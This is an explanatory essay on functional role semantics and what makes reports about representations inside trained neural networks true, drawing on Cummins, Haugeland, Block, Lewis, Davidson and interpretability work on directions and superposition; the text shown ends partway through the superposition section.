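# Functional role and the content of internal representations in neural networks

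## What does it mean to ask what a part of a network represents?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the insides of trained networks, and they often report that some part of a network represents something, such as a curve, a dog's head, or the mood of a sentence. Functional role semantics, a theory from the philosophy of mind that is decades older than today's networks, is about what would make such a report true. According to the theory, an internal state has its content because of its functional role, meaning what typically produces the state and what the state produces in turn.

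Suppose a network sorts photographs by what they show. Researchers record its internal activity on a few thousand pictures and find a pattern that appears when a picture shows a horse and hardly ever otherwise. This correlation doesn't show that the pattern represents horses, because photographs of horses often also contain fields, fences and riders. One image classifier learned to label pictures as horses by a source tag in the lower-left corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures in its training set carried. A pattern that responded only to that tag would still appear far more often with horses than with cars. What would make the pattern a representation of horses, rather than something that merely occurs alongside them?

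The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical or computational item that carries the content, in this case the pattern of activity. The *content* is what the representation is about, or what it presents as being the case. Here the content is horses, if the researchers' label is right. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan counts both as essential to a representation, which has meaning and also exists physically, so it can cause things.

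Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation, the part of the network that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a blog post on the distinction, collects examples from well-known papers. Some sentences describe weights as connecting features inside the network, while others describe a neuron as responding to a feature of the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Confusing vehicle with content also confuses the question of whether a network represents dogs or just fluffy things, which is about content, with the question of whether it does so with one unit or many, which is about vehicles. Someone could answer the second question completely without knowing what the vehicle represents.

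Contents also differ in kind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network might represent objects and properties, or whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The horse pattern could stand for the property of being a horse or for the claim that there is a horse in this picture, which, unlike the property, can be false.

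### What a network consists of

A network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function (a common choice turns negative sums into zero). The number that comes out is the unit's *activation* on that input. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

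a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant that belongs to the unit, and f is the fixed function. In a picture classifier the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer has one unit for each label. The label with the highest activation is the network's answer. Once training is over the weights stay the same, while the activations change with every picture.

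The activations of one layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A *direction* in that space assigns a fixed weight to each unit. Suppose a layer of three units has activations (2, 0, 1), and take the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). To find how far the activations extend along that direction, multiply the matching entries and add: 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. Directions matter because single units are often poor candidates for vehicles. As Williams and colleagues recount, early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units might encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. As networks grew larger and more complex, many researchers came to suspect that the vehicles are directions spread across many units, and that there are more of these directions than units, all nearly at right angles to one another.

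Language models split text into short pieces and keep a vector for each piece. They also have *attention heads*, which move information between these vectors. For each piece, an attention head computes how much to draw on each of the other pieces (in most language models, only the earlier ones) and adds a mixture of information from them, in those proportions, to the piece's vector.

A network's weights start out random, and training sets them. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. Nobody assigns a job to a unit or a direction. A programmer can say what a variable in an ordinary program was meant to hold, but nobody intended the horse pattern to hold anything, so its content has to depend on something other than a designer's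 intention.

Machine-learning papers tend to avoid this question because they use "representation" for any activation pattern between input and output, which is a weaker sense than the one at issue. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe this weaker sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. They accept it as an engineering term but object to sliding from it into the stronger sense. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), who compared networks by checking whether inputs with similar activation patterns in one network also had similar patterns in another. Agreement rose as the networks got bigger and better, even between networks that handle different kinds of data, and Huh's group took this as a sign that the networks were converging on the structure of reality. That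 conclusion requires the stronger sense of "representation", but the measurement requires only the weaker one. Even if two networks grouped a set of photographs in exactly the same way, the reason could be either the horses or the tag.

### Four candidate bases for content

Philosophers have proposed several things that might give a representation its content. *Meaning and mental representation* (Cummins, 1989) discusses four of them: covariation, resemblance, a history of selection, and functional role.

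The simplest answer is covariation, the idea that a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, usually because one causes the other. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* finds forerunners of this idea in Plato, Aristotle and John Locke, and in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his book, Cummins finds the version Jerry Fodor defended in 1987 remarkably similar to Locke's. But every state occurs with too many things. A brain state caused by a dog also covaries with the pattern of light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. Errors add a further difficulty. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state, it is unclear whether the state represents dogs and is mistaken, or represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It may grow with the size of the network, since Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger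 models offer more chances for activations to correlate by accident with whatever property a researcher is looking for. Cummins objected instead that cognitive scientists use representations to explain how a system gets into states that covary with the world, and that this explanation is circular if representing is nothing more than covarying with the world.

A resemblance theory of representation seems to work only if it compares structures, since nothing in a network shares a horse's properties, such as being brown or having hooves. A metro map looks nothing like a city, but the order of stations on the map matches the order of stations under the streets. In a network, the horse pattern might lie close to the zebra pattern and far from the lorry pattern, much as horses are more like zebras than like lorries. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers have begun to use correspondences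 of this sort to work out what language models represent. On this view, a pattern has content only as part of a family of patterns that, as a whole, matches something. Such matches may be too easy to find, because an arrangement of animals by body shape could look much like an arrangement of the same animals by habitat.

Teleosemantics bases content on a history of selection. In Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, representations are states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and those conditions are the content. A state has this function because earlier states of the same kind guided behaviour successfully, which is why the system still has states of that kind. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to perform its function. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that a lightning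 strike produces by accident. Swampman has the man's internal organisation but none of his history, so on the classical view his states are about nothing. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's reply that learning from feedback can supply the history as well as evolution can, and that Swampman would acquire contents once he began to learn. If so, training should supply the history for a network, but it would not automatically give the network's states the contents researchers want. If the source tag helped the network get its labels right, the same history is some reason to count the horse pattern as a tag detector.

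On the functional role view, a state's content comes from its place in the computation. Chalmers gives the textbook case in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. A mental symbol AND stands for conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q together lead to accepting P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads to accepting each of them. Nothing outside the system needs to resemble "and" or cause the symbol. For the horse pattern, one would ask what activates it (perhaps patterns for manes, hooves and long faces) and what it does next, such as whether it raises the score for "horse", lowers the score for "car", and makes a pattern for saddles more likely to count as a saddle than as a handbag. A pattern that only the tag could activate, and that only raised the score for one label, would have a much more limited role, and "horse" would be a strange name for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's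 *Conceptual Role Semantics* offers an argument for the role view along these lines: someone who merely responds differently to red things is no better off than a thermostat, and to have the concept *red*, a person must also know that what is red is coloured and is not blue.

### Causal, computational and conceptual roles

Defining a state's functional role as what produces it and what it produces is still too loose, because a state produces many different things. Cummins distinguishes three kinds of role that people often confuse, in *Interpretational Semantics*, the central chapter of his book, and in the chapter after it.

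A state's *causal role* includes all its physical causes and effects. For example, when the horse pattern appears, the chip running the network draws current and warms up slightly. These effects make no difference to the network's answer. Many of them would change if the network ran on a different make of chip, though the arithmetic would stay the same.

A state's *computational role* consists only of its links to other computational states. The horse pattern is linked to the earlier activations and weights that determine it, and to the later activations it alters. Its computational role excludes the heat, along with anything too small, or too remote in space or time, to affect the outcome of the computation.

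The *conceptual role* of a state is narrower still. It covers the part the state plays in inference and other cognitive processes, as when a thinker moves from "this is a horse" to "this is an animal". Computational roles are wider because, as Cummins observes, almost every program has side effects that are irrelevant to its logic. A program that adds up a bill may leave old values in memory or write a line to a log file. These effects are part of the machine's computation but have no bearing on the sum. Cummins also mentions what follows when a program stores a symbol at the wrong address. If the symbol means *cat*, the wrong address is part of its computational role but not part of its meaning.

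How finely we distinguish contents depends on which kind of role we take to fix them. If causal role fixes content, the same network running on two makes of chip could have states with different contents, which hardly anyone wants to accept. If conceptual role fixes it, differences in chips or log files don't affect content.

It is harder to say which effects belong to the conceptual role without assuming what the theory is supposed to explain. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), by Ned Block, a leading defender of the approach, compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring. Herring affect what they eat and what eats them, among other things, but their culinary role includes only what bears on human dining. Likewise, a state's conceptual role includes only the part of its total causal role that mediates inference, decision and the like. Block's encyclopedia entry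 *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998) describes it more briefly as functional role minus the non-semantic causes and effects. That subtraction is easy only if we already know which causes and effects are semantic. Cummins argues that we also can't count only the causes and effects a state has *as a representation*, because the role was meant to define what being a representation is.

The standard functionalist reply is to define all of a system's cognitive states and processes together, by their relations to one another and to inputs and outputs, without mentioning meaning. Cummins grants that this works as a definition. Another reason he prefers computational roles is that conceptual roles tie representation to thinking, but a pocket calculator represents numbers without having beliefs about them.

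That seems the right choice for networks too. It lets researchers ask what the horse pattern represents without first deciding whether an image classifier reasons. It also gives them something definite to examine, because the weights fix how every activation depends on earlier ones. Block stresses that a state's role includes what it *would* have produced had other states been different, so researchers can study roles by altering internal states and observing the results, as well as by recording what the network does without intervention.

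The drawback is that the side effects come back in, along with an old worry about how much of a role counts. If I infer *dangerous* from *tiger* and you don't, do we mean different things by "tiger"? Block raises the case and concedes that his theory can't rely on a distinction between inferences that belong to a word's meaning and inferences that only reflect what someone believes. He suggests replacing the choice between same and different meaning with degrees of similarity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is circular, because two people's roles are similar if they make many of the same inferences, but inferences are the same only if the concepts in them are. The worry is a practical one for networks. Training a classifier for one more day slightly shifts nearly every weight, and nearly every role with it. It would be absurd to say that the horse pattern's content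 had changed as a result, so a role theorist needs either a tolerance for small differences or a reason to count some links and ignore others.

### Where role theories came from, and what they try to explain

The idea grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Chalmers finds roots of it in the work of Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. Sellars has the best claim to be the founder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with the first explicit functionalist treatment of intentional states (states that are about something), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the first systematic theory that put inference at the centre of meaning.

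Gilbert Harman moved the idea from public language to thought. Symbols are used in communication, as when one person tells another a total, and in calculation, as when someone adds up a column. In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman took calculation as basic and argued that a concept's content comes from how a thinker uses it in reasoning. Of the founding versions, this one applies most directly to a neural network, whose internal states are used in calculation rather than communication. Harman also thought that a concept's role had to include its relations to things in the world, whereas Block limited roles to what happens inside the thinker's body.

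Hartry Field gave the approach a precise form in 1977, using degrees of belief. Two sentences A and B have the same role for a person if and only if, for every other sentence C,

P(A | C) = P(B | C)

Two sentences A and B have the same role for a person if the person would always consider them equally probable, whatever else the person came to accept. "Table salt dissolves" and "sodium chloride dissolves" concern the same stuff, but someone who has never heard that salt is sodium chloride could find one more probable than the other. Block admired the definition's precision but declined to adopt it, partly because a role made of probabilities is not quite a causal role. Cognitive scientists had independently arrived at much the same view, which they called procedural semantics. Block noted in 1986 that they and the philosophers did not cite each other.

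All of these are answers to a question in what Block calls metaphysical semantics, the study of what it is about a person that gives their words and thoughts any meaning at all. Block distinguishes this from linguistic semantics, the study of what given expressions mean and how they combine. Because role theories belong to the metaphysical kind, they will not supply a dictionary. Interpretability researchers have compiled long lists that resemble dictionaries, in which one direction stands for horses, another for wheels and a third for the French language. A theory of content is meant to explain what makes an entry on such a list correct, or, in the example Williams and colleagues use, why a state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

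Cummins doubted that role theories, as they stood, could explain meaning. They hold that a state with a certain place in a structure of causal or computational relations means *cat*, but they don't explain why having such a place should give the state any meaning at all. The doubt applies equally to neural networks. A complete record of how each activation in the classifier depends on the others would contain only numbers, with nothing to indicate that any of the activations represents horses.

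## How could a formal system running inside a mind come to be about the outside world?

Cummins explains his doubt in *Interpretational Semantics* and the chapter after it, where he describes ordinary role theories as his own account "with about half the story missing". A record of how a network's activations depend on one another describes one set of relations. The missing half is a second set, outside the network, that the first must match. On this view, an activation represents horses if its relations to other activations match the relations horses have to other things. The account therefore depends on what it takes for two sets of relations to match, which is clearest in systems much simpler than an image classifier.

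### Games whose pieces mean nothing

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, defined a *formal system* as something like a game in which a player moves tokens according to rules. To define one, we need only specify the tokens, their starting positions, and the legal moves from each position. His first example is a solitaire game that starts with thirty-two pegs filling every hole but the middle one on a cross-shaped board. The only legal move is to jump one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the neighbour. The player tries to finish with a single peg in the middle.

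Nothing outside the game makes any difference to it, so the weather and the colour and price of the pegs are irrelevant. A peg is either in a hole or not, with no borderline cases, and a player can settle whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland calls a system like this *digital*.

Because only the pattern of moves matters, two games that look nothing alike can be the same game. Haugeland describes a form of peg solitaire played with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. Each domino corresponds to a hole, with the letter giving its row and the numeral its column, and a domino in the first basket corresponds to a hole with a peg in it. All the dominoes start in the first basket except D4, which starts in the second. A move switches three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, each to the other basket. It is legal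 if the middle domino and one of its neighbours are in the first basket and the other neighbour is in the second. Switching D2, D3 and D4 at the start is the same move as jumping the peg in D2 over the peg in D3.

Haugeland calls two such games *formally equivalent*. Every position in one has a counterpart in the other, the starting positions correspond, and whenever a player can get from one position to another in either game, a player of the other game can get from the counterpart of the first position to the counterpart of the second.

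An *automatic* formal system is a physical device that makes the moves itself, like a chess set that plays without anyone touching it. Haugeland traces the idea to the abstract machines of the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine has storage bins, each holding one token, and a set of units, each with its own rule. At every step, one unit checks the token in one bin, puts whatever token its rule specifies into another bin, and passes control to the next unit. None of these operations depends on what the tokens mean.

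Computers are automatic formal systems in this sense. Haugeland puts algebra in the same category as chess. The tokens are equations, the starting position is a list of equations that the player may assume, and a move adds a new equation to the list. One rule lets the player cancel a term that appears on both sides. The rule applies to the shape of the equation, so a device could follow it without anything in the device standing for a number.

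In 1651 Thomas Hobbes proposed that reasoning is a kind of reckoning. But how a rule of reasoning applies to a thought seems to depend on what the thought means, so something in the head would have to understand the thoughts in order to apply the rules. A theory of thinking can't explain thinking by putting a second thinker inside the first. An automatic formal system avoids this problem because its rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, so it can follow them without an inner thinker. But meaning then plays no part in running the system, so if the tokens mean something, their meaning has to come from somewhere else.

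### Finding a key

An *interpretation* assigns things outside the system to its tokens. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, a page of course material that follows Haugeland, explains this with a puzzle he suggested. The tokens are the letters *a* to *n*. The system takes a row of letters and adds one or more letters to the end. It adds *ce* to *aka*, *b* to *bkfnb*, and *egj* to *cgmami*.

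This starts to make sense when someone reads the fourteen letters as the ten digits and the four signs of arithmetic, which can be paired in about 87 billion ways. Under one key, *a* means 7, *k* means plus, *c* means 1 and *e* means 4, so the first row becomes 7 + 7, followed by 14. The third row becomes 12 × 7 × 5, followed by 420.

Other keys fail in different ways. If *a* is a plus sign and *k* is 6, the first row begins "+ 6 +", which is gibberish. If *a* is 0, *k* is plus, *c* is 2 and *e* is 4, the row is grammatical but means that 0 + 0 is 24. A good key has to make the rows true as well as grammatical. The Open University states this as a requirement that the system's rules, when applied to something true under the interpretation, always lead to something true.

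The second row takes more judgement. Under the good key, *bkfnb* is 3 + 6 / 3 and the system's answer is 3. By the usual convention, division comes first and the answer should be 5. The row is true only if we work from left to right, as some cheap calculators do, so that 3 + 6 gives 9 and 9 / 3 gives 3. Since the other rows come out right, it seems more sensible to conclude that the system works from left to right than to call this row a mistake. In doing so, we adjust our reading of the system to make its answer correct, and much of what follows concerns how far such adjustment may go.

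### Why an adding machine represents numbers

Cummins turns this informal test into a condition. Suppose someone presses clear, 2, plus, 3 and equals on an adding machine, and the display shows "5". The machine reliably takes sequences of button presses to displays, and Cummins calls this function *g*. The machine *satisfies* g, meaning that the things g relates are literally events and states of the machine. It can't satisfy addition in the same way. Addition relates numbers, and whatever numbers are, they aren't states of a machine on a desk. What the machine can do is *instantiate* addition. It does so if there is an interpretation I such that

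g(x) = y iff +(I(x)) = I(y)

where x is a sequence of presses, y is a display, and "iff" is short for "if and only if". In the example, I takes the presses to the pair of numbers (2, 3) and the display to the number 5. The left side is true because those presses produce that display, and the right side is true because 2 + 3 = 5.

In other words, the machine adds if two routes from the presses always lead to the same number. We can let the machine run and then interpret the display, or we can interpret the presses and then add. Cummins calls his diagram of these routes the Tower Bridge picture, after the bridge in London. The lower span is the machine's computation, the upper span is addition, and the towers are the interpretation.

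The condition doesn't mention the labels on the buttons. Suppose a factory worker swaps the labels "2" and "7", so that pressing "2", plus and "3" displays "10". The machine is right every time if we interpret the button labelled "2" as standing for seven, but this answer is wrong if we go by the labels. Everyone would say that the button has the wrong label. Cummins points out that we could not say this unless the button had a meaning in the machine that was independent of its label.

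He also imagines archaeologists digging up a device that they know, from old documents, to be an adding machine. They can turn its handle, but they can't use it to add until they find an interpretation that maps its movements to sums. Finding one is a discovery about the device. The condition requires that a suitable interpretation exist, even if nobody knows it for centuries.

Cummins thinks that a calculator represents numbers because it adds. We would normally say the reverse, that it adds because it represents numbers and operates on them correctly. He allows that this is right in a sense, but he considers his own explanation more important. Once we know that the display, read as a number, always gives the sum of the numbers entered, there is no further fact to find out about whether the display "5" really represents five.

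Cummins gives the same answer to the question of why a state's place in a structure should give it a meaning. The state has a meaning because the structure simulates something else, and its place alone would not be enough. If the simulated function relates cats to other things, the state that the interpretation pairs with cats represents cats, because it tracks them in the simulation. Cummins adds that we call states representations when it is important to see the process as an instance of something else, in reply to the worry that his account makes representation too common. All sorts of processes take inputs to outputs. A mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings, and a cook following a recipe turns eggs into hollandaise sauce. Nobody needs to see the hollandaise as anything else, but we do need to see a display's lit segments as a number, since otherwise they are just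 a pattern.

### Galileo's triangle

Cummins's second case is Galileo's use of plane figures to work out how far moving bodies travel. A line stood for a stretch of time, lines at right angles to it stood for speeds, and areas stood for distances. Suppose a body starts from rest and speeds up evenly, reaching 10 metres per second after 4 seconds. The figure is a right-angled triangle with a base of 4 and a height of 10, so its area is 20, and the body travels 20 metres. A second body that moves for the same time at a steady 5 metres per second corresponds to a rectangle with a base of 4 and a height of 5. The rectangle's area is also 20, and the second body travels 20 metres too. Someone who proves that the triangle and the rectangle have equal areas can therefore learn that the two bodies travel the same distance without watching either of them move.

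Galileo chose areas to stand for distances, but Cummins argues that his choice was not enough to make them do so. Areas represent distances because the laws of geometry constrain areas in the same way that the laws of motion constrain distances. Perimeters would not have represented distances even if Galileo had meant them to, because the triangle's perimeter is about 24.8 and the rectangle's is 18, even though the two bodies travel equally far.

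Cummins calls this kind of representation *s-representation*, with the "s" for simulation. It is how a graph represents a set of data or a parabola represents the path of a ball. Mathematical modellers take for granted that it comes in degrees. According to Cummins, Galileo's system was not quite right, and the geometry of the time could not have made it exactly right, but it did far better than its competitors. Modellers also take for granted that a model represents something only relative to a target. The same triangles represent falling bodies imperfectly and plane figures perfectly, and it would be a misunderstanding to ask which of the two they *really* represent.

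It also follows that a symbol can gain or lose its content without changing. A programmer writing a program to play bridge might use the symbol "K-clubs" for the king of clubs. If the program plays hopelessly, "K-clubs" still means the king of clubs to the programmer, but according to Cummins it doesn't represent that card in the program. Repairing the part of the program that chooses which card to lead might make "K-clubs" represent the card, even though the symbol stays the same. Similarly, even if a direction in one layer of an image classifier matched the presence of horses perfectly, it would not s-represent horses unless the later layers used it suitably.

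Cummins meant this as an account of the representation that computational theories of the mind need to explain how a system reasons or perceives, not as a theory of what people's thoughts are about. He doubted that this kind of representation was the same thing as the content of beliefs and desires.

### Interpretations that do the machine's work

The condition on I is too easy to meet as it stands. Suppose someone claims that our adding machine also multiplies. We enter 2 and 2, and the display shows "4", which is the product of 2 and 2. Then we enter 1 and 3. The display shows "4" again, but 1 × 3 is 3, so this time "4" has to stand for three. They can defend the claim for any inputs by reading each display as the product of the numbers entered, but then they are doing the multiplication themselves, without using the display.

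Cummins calls this cheating. He requires interpretations to be *direct*, meaning that the system has to do the computing and the interpretation has to be relatively trivial. He admits that he can't define directness. Forbidding the interpreter to calculate isn't enough, because a cheat could prepare an enormous table of answers in advance and look them up. Forbidding interpretations that take effort would exclude too much. An adding machine that works in base 3 really does add, though most of us would find reading its display about as hard as doing the sum. He suggests that directness should depend on something like the complexity of the interpretation itself, regardless of who uses it.

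In the end, he assumes that somebody will find a definition of interpretation that rules out cheating. He argues that the standard explanation of how calculators add is correct and depends on such a notion, so one must exist. This is reasonable enough for calculators, whose designers knew what they were building. It is less reassuring for a trained network, because nobody has a standard explanation to start from, and a researcher with a sufficiently elaborate decoding scheme could find almost anything in its activations.

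### Reasoning first, meaning second

This account reverses an order of explanation familiar from rationalist philosophy. A rationalist starts from ideas that already mean something and reasons from them to how things are. In his *Meditations*, René Descartes finds in himself the idea of a perfect being, takes himself to understand it clearly, and argues from it that such a being exists. Here, we start with reasoning machinery that runs on tokens that don't yet mean anything. To work out what they mean, we ask which states of the outside world would make the machinery's moves come out best, and we read its constants, the tokens that could name things or states of affairs, as standing for those states.

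Cummins calls the computational theory of the mind "rationalist to the core" because it counts a system as thinking only if its conclusions are reasonable given its inputs. This requirement may limit the theory to domains that have laws to simulate. He doesn't describe his own view as a reversal, but the two descriptions are compatible, because the reversal is about where meaning comes from and good reasoning remains the standard of success whichever order of explanation is used.

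Suppose, for example, that a system has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and one rule: if *a*, then *b*. We suspect that one token stands for rain and the other for wet ground, and we have a record of 100 days. The rule is false on a given day only if what *a* stands for is true that day and what *b* stands for is not.

| Days | Rain? | Wet ground? | *a* = rain, *b* = wet ground | *a* = wet ground, *b* = rain |
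|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | yes | rule holds | rule holds |
| 10 | no | yes | rule holds | rule fails |
| 60 | no | no | rule holds | rule holds |

If *a* is rain and *b* is wet ground, the rule holds on all 100 days. If we swap them, it holds on only 90, because on the other ten the ground was wet without rain. The first reading fits better, so on this account *a* means rain.

The wrong reading scores as high as 90 out of 100 because the 60 dry days don't test the rule, yet both readings get credit for them. If we count only the days on which the "if" part is true, the first reading scores 30 out of 30 and the second 30 out of 40. The ranking is the same here, but the two ways of counting might disagree on messier data, so anyone who appeals to fit has to say how they measure it. A single rule is also far too little evidence for choosing a reading. If *a* stood for something that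 never happens, the rule would hold on all 100 days whatever *b* stood for. A serious case would involve many rules that share tokens, and a reading that fit one rule better could fit another worse.

We used only the weather record and the rule. We never asked when *a* turns up inside the system, which a covariation theorist would have checked first. This avoids the circularity that Cummins found in covariation theories. But it also means that a system sealed in a windowless box, whose tokens came up at random, would get exactly the same interpretation. Many people will feel that it is a mistake to say such a system has a token for rain.

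A method that always chooses the best-fitting interpretation can also hide a system's mistakes. People who see wet ground in the morning sometimes wrongly infer that it rained. If a system made the same hasty inference, the method would instead interpret it as flawlessly inferring wet ground from rain.

### Lewis's detective

The philosopher David Lewis had a closely related idea about how new words in science get their meaning. A physicist who introduces the word "electron" can't point to one, and usually can't define it in everyday words either. In "How to Define Theoretical Terms" (1970), Lewis argued that the theory which introduces the words can define them all at once. First write the theory as one long sentence,

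T(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

where the t's are the new terms and everything else in the sentence is language we already understand. Next, replace each new term with a variable. The result no longer uses the new words and claims only that there are some things, x₁ to xₙ, that are related in the way the theory describes. If exactly one set of things is related in that way, the new terms name those things, each according to its place in the theory.

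Two years later Lewis illustrated this with a detective who tells an audience that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did and when, without saying who they are. If exactly one group of three people did all those things, the detective was talking about them. Lewis also allowed for slightly mistaken theories, so if the detective had one of the times wrong, X would still be whoever came close enough to fitting the story. Lewis applied the same method to words for mental states, treating common-sense psychology as the theory. Functionalists use this technique to define all mental states together.

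In the rain example, *a* and *b* are like the detective's X and Y, and the rule is like a very short story about them. But Lewis's detective also uses words that the listeners already understand, such as "murder" and "conspired", and these rule out nearly everybody in the world. In a formal system every constant is a new term, so we have only the pattern of moves, and more things can fit that pattern than can fit the detective's story.

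### Charity

Donald Davidson arrived at the idea of best fit by considering, in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), how someone could interpret speakers of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speakers accept and in what circumstances. But whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was to hold belief fixed by assuming that the speakers are mostly right about their surroundings, and then to work out what their sentences must mean. If German speakers accept "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and reject it otherwise, the natural conclusion is that the sentence means that it is raining. Without the assumption, the interpreter could just as well decide that it means the sun is shining and that the speakers are always wrong about the weather.

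This assumption is called the *principle of charity*. Davidson held that an interpreter must make it, because if we found that somebody's beliefs were nearly all false, we would have no good reason to think we had identified the beliefs correctly. The same argument applies to the adding machine. If we interpreted it in a way that made most of its sums wrong, we would have no reason to say that it was adding.

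Lewis published a paper with the same title the following year and gave charity a different standard. He started from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked what would settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He argued that we should attribute to Karl the beliefs he *ought* to have, given his evidence and upbringing, even where they are false. Suppose Karl is indoors and hears water from a neighbour's hose drumming on the roof. If we interpret him as believing that it is raining, we attribute a false belief to him. That counts slightly against the interpretation if charity means interpreting people as having true beliefs. By Lewis's standard it doesn't, because anyone in Karl's position would have concluded that it was raining.

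Lewis's version seems the better guide for our system with one rule. It had rained on 30 of the 40 days when the ground was wet, so a system that could detect only wet ground would be reasonable to expect rain. But to read it that way, we would need to know what evidence the system had, and the rule and the weather record don't include that. Charity of this kind needs facts about how a system is connected to its surroundings, which an account based only on fit to the rules leaves out.

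### A best-fit theory written as a program

June Ku has written a theory of this kind as computer code in a project called MetaEthical.AI, which aims to specify what an AI would need to compute to find out what people value. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku's introduction to the code, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a person's brain. The first task is to find the *decision algorithm* the brain runs, meaning a description of the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences.

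Ku's outline of the theory, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, lists what the best algorithm must achieve. Brain states must map to states of the algorithm so that two routes from a brain state to a decision always arrive at the same result. This is very close to Cummins's condition, with neurons in place of buttons. Many algorithms might pass that test, so further criteria rank them. The algorithm should compress, or briefly summarize, how the brain moves from state to state, and it should explain as much of the brain as possible. As a form of charity, it should also have coherent degrees of belief and choose sensible means to its ends.

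Compression may supply some of what Cummins wanted from directness. Claiming that an adding machine multiplies doesn't shorten the description of the machine, because the interpretation has to contain all the multiplication. But the criteria can conflict. An algorithm that makes a person look more coherent might summarise the person's actual brain less well, and the weight given to each criterion could change which beliefs the person turns out to have. Nobody can settle this by running the program, so the case for these particular criteria rests on philosophical argument. Ku conceded, in answer to a reader's question, that the length of the shortest possible description is uncomputable and has to be approximated, and that the other steps might take an astronomical amount of computing.

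Ku suggests that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a more complex system comes to refer to outside things through the way it reasons. Suppose a robot has a damp sensor in its foot and a microphone. If it treats the two signals as unrelated, the best interpretation of its tokens will mention only the signals. But suppose it expects the drumming noise whenever the damp signal comes from overhead water, and stops expecting either signal once it has rolled under a roof. Then taking its tokens to refer to the cause of both signals, which is rain, explains its behaviour better than taking them to refer to the signals themselves.

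## Does a trained network have parts that work like the terms of a formal system?

Haugeland could list the tokens of peg solitaire before anyone made a move, and the buttons of Cummins's adding machine are in plain view, but a trained network comes with no list of its tokens. It does run on a computer, and every computer is an automatic formal system, so in one sense its tokens are numbers and its rules are multiplication, addition and the fixed function that each unit applies. But interpreting the network at that level would mean assigning each of an enormous number of activations to something outside the network, and most of them probably stand for nothing on their own.

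Functional role semantics needs a coarser description of the network, with fewer and larger terms. We would have to be able to tell when a term is present, and it should contribute in much the same way wherever it appears. The rules would be the regular ways in which some terms cause others. It seems natural to look for the terms among the activations and the rules among the weights, which stay the same across inputs.

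### Units and directions

Many single units are poor candidates for terms, though they would be the most convenient ones, because they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues describe this problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by 29 researchers. Early researchers had studied units one at a time, following the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the individual nerve cell as the basic working part of the nervous system. Suppose a unit responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If we read it as *cat*, it is wrong whenever it responds to a car. If we read it as *cat or car*, we give it a content that later layers may never use, since other units can supply the information that distinguishes the two. Attention heads mix functions in the same way. Whole layers are too coarse to serve as terms, and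 some evidence suggests that one representation can extend over several of them.

Directions in a layer's activation space are better candidates for terms. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks represent concepts as such directions. Sharkey and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two claims: adding the vectors for two concepts represents both together, and a more intense concept has a longer vector in the same direction. A picture of a red circle would then produce roughly the sum of a *red* vector and a *circle* vector. The next layer could easily pick out either one, because each of its units computes a weighted sum, which can measure how far the activations extend along a direction.

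The weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts in this way, has good support. Probes can often read a concept off a direction, and adding a direction to a network's activations often changes the output in the expected way. The strong version, that networks represent all concepts in this way, is false for at least some networks, according to the same review.

### Three features in two dimensions

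A layer has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has units. The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks use more directions than this to represent features, which works as long as each feature is rarely present.

Suppose a layer of two units has to keep track of dogs, wheels and trees. Three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, so the best we can do is to space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

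dog = (1, 0), wheel = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

A unit in the next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along that feature's direction and changing any negative result to zero. If the picture shows only a dog, the activations are (1, 0). They measure 1 along the dog direction and 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5 along the wheel direction. The −0.5 is unwanted, since the picture has no wheel, and is called *interference*.

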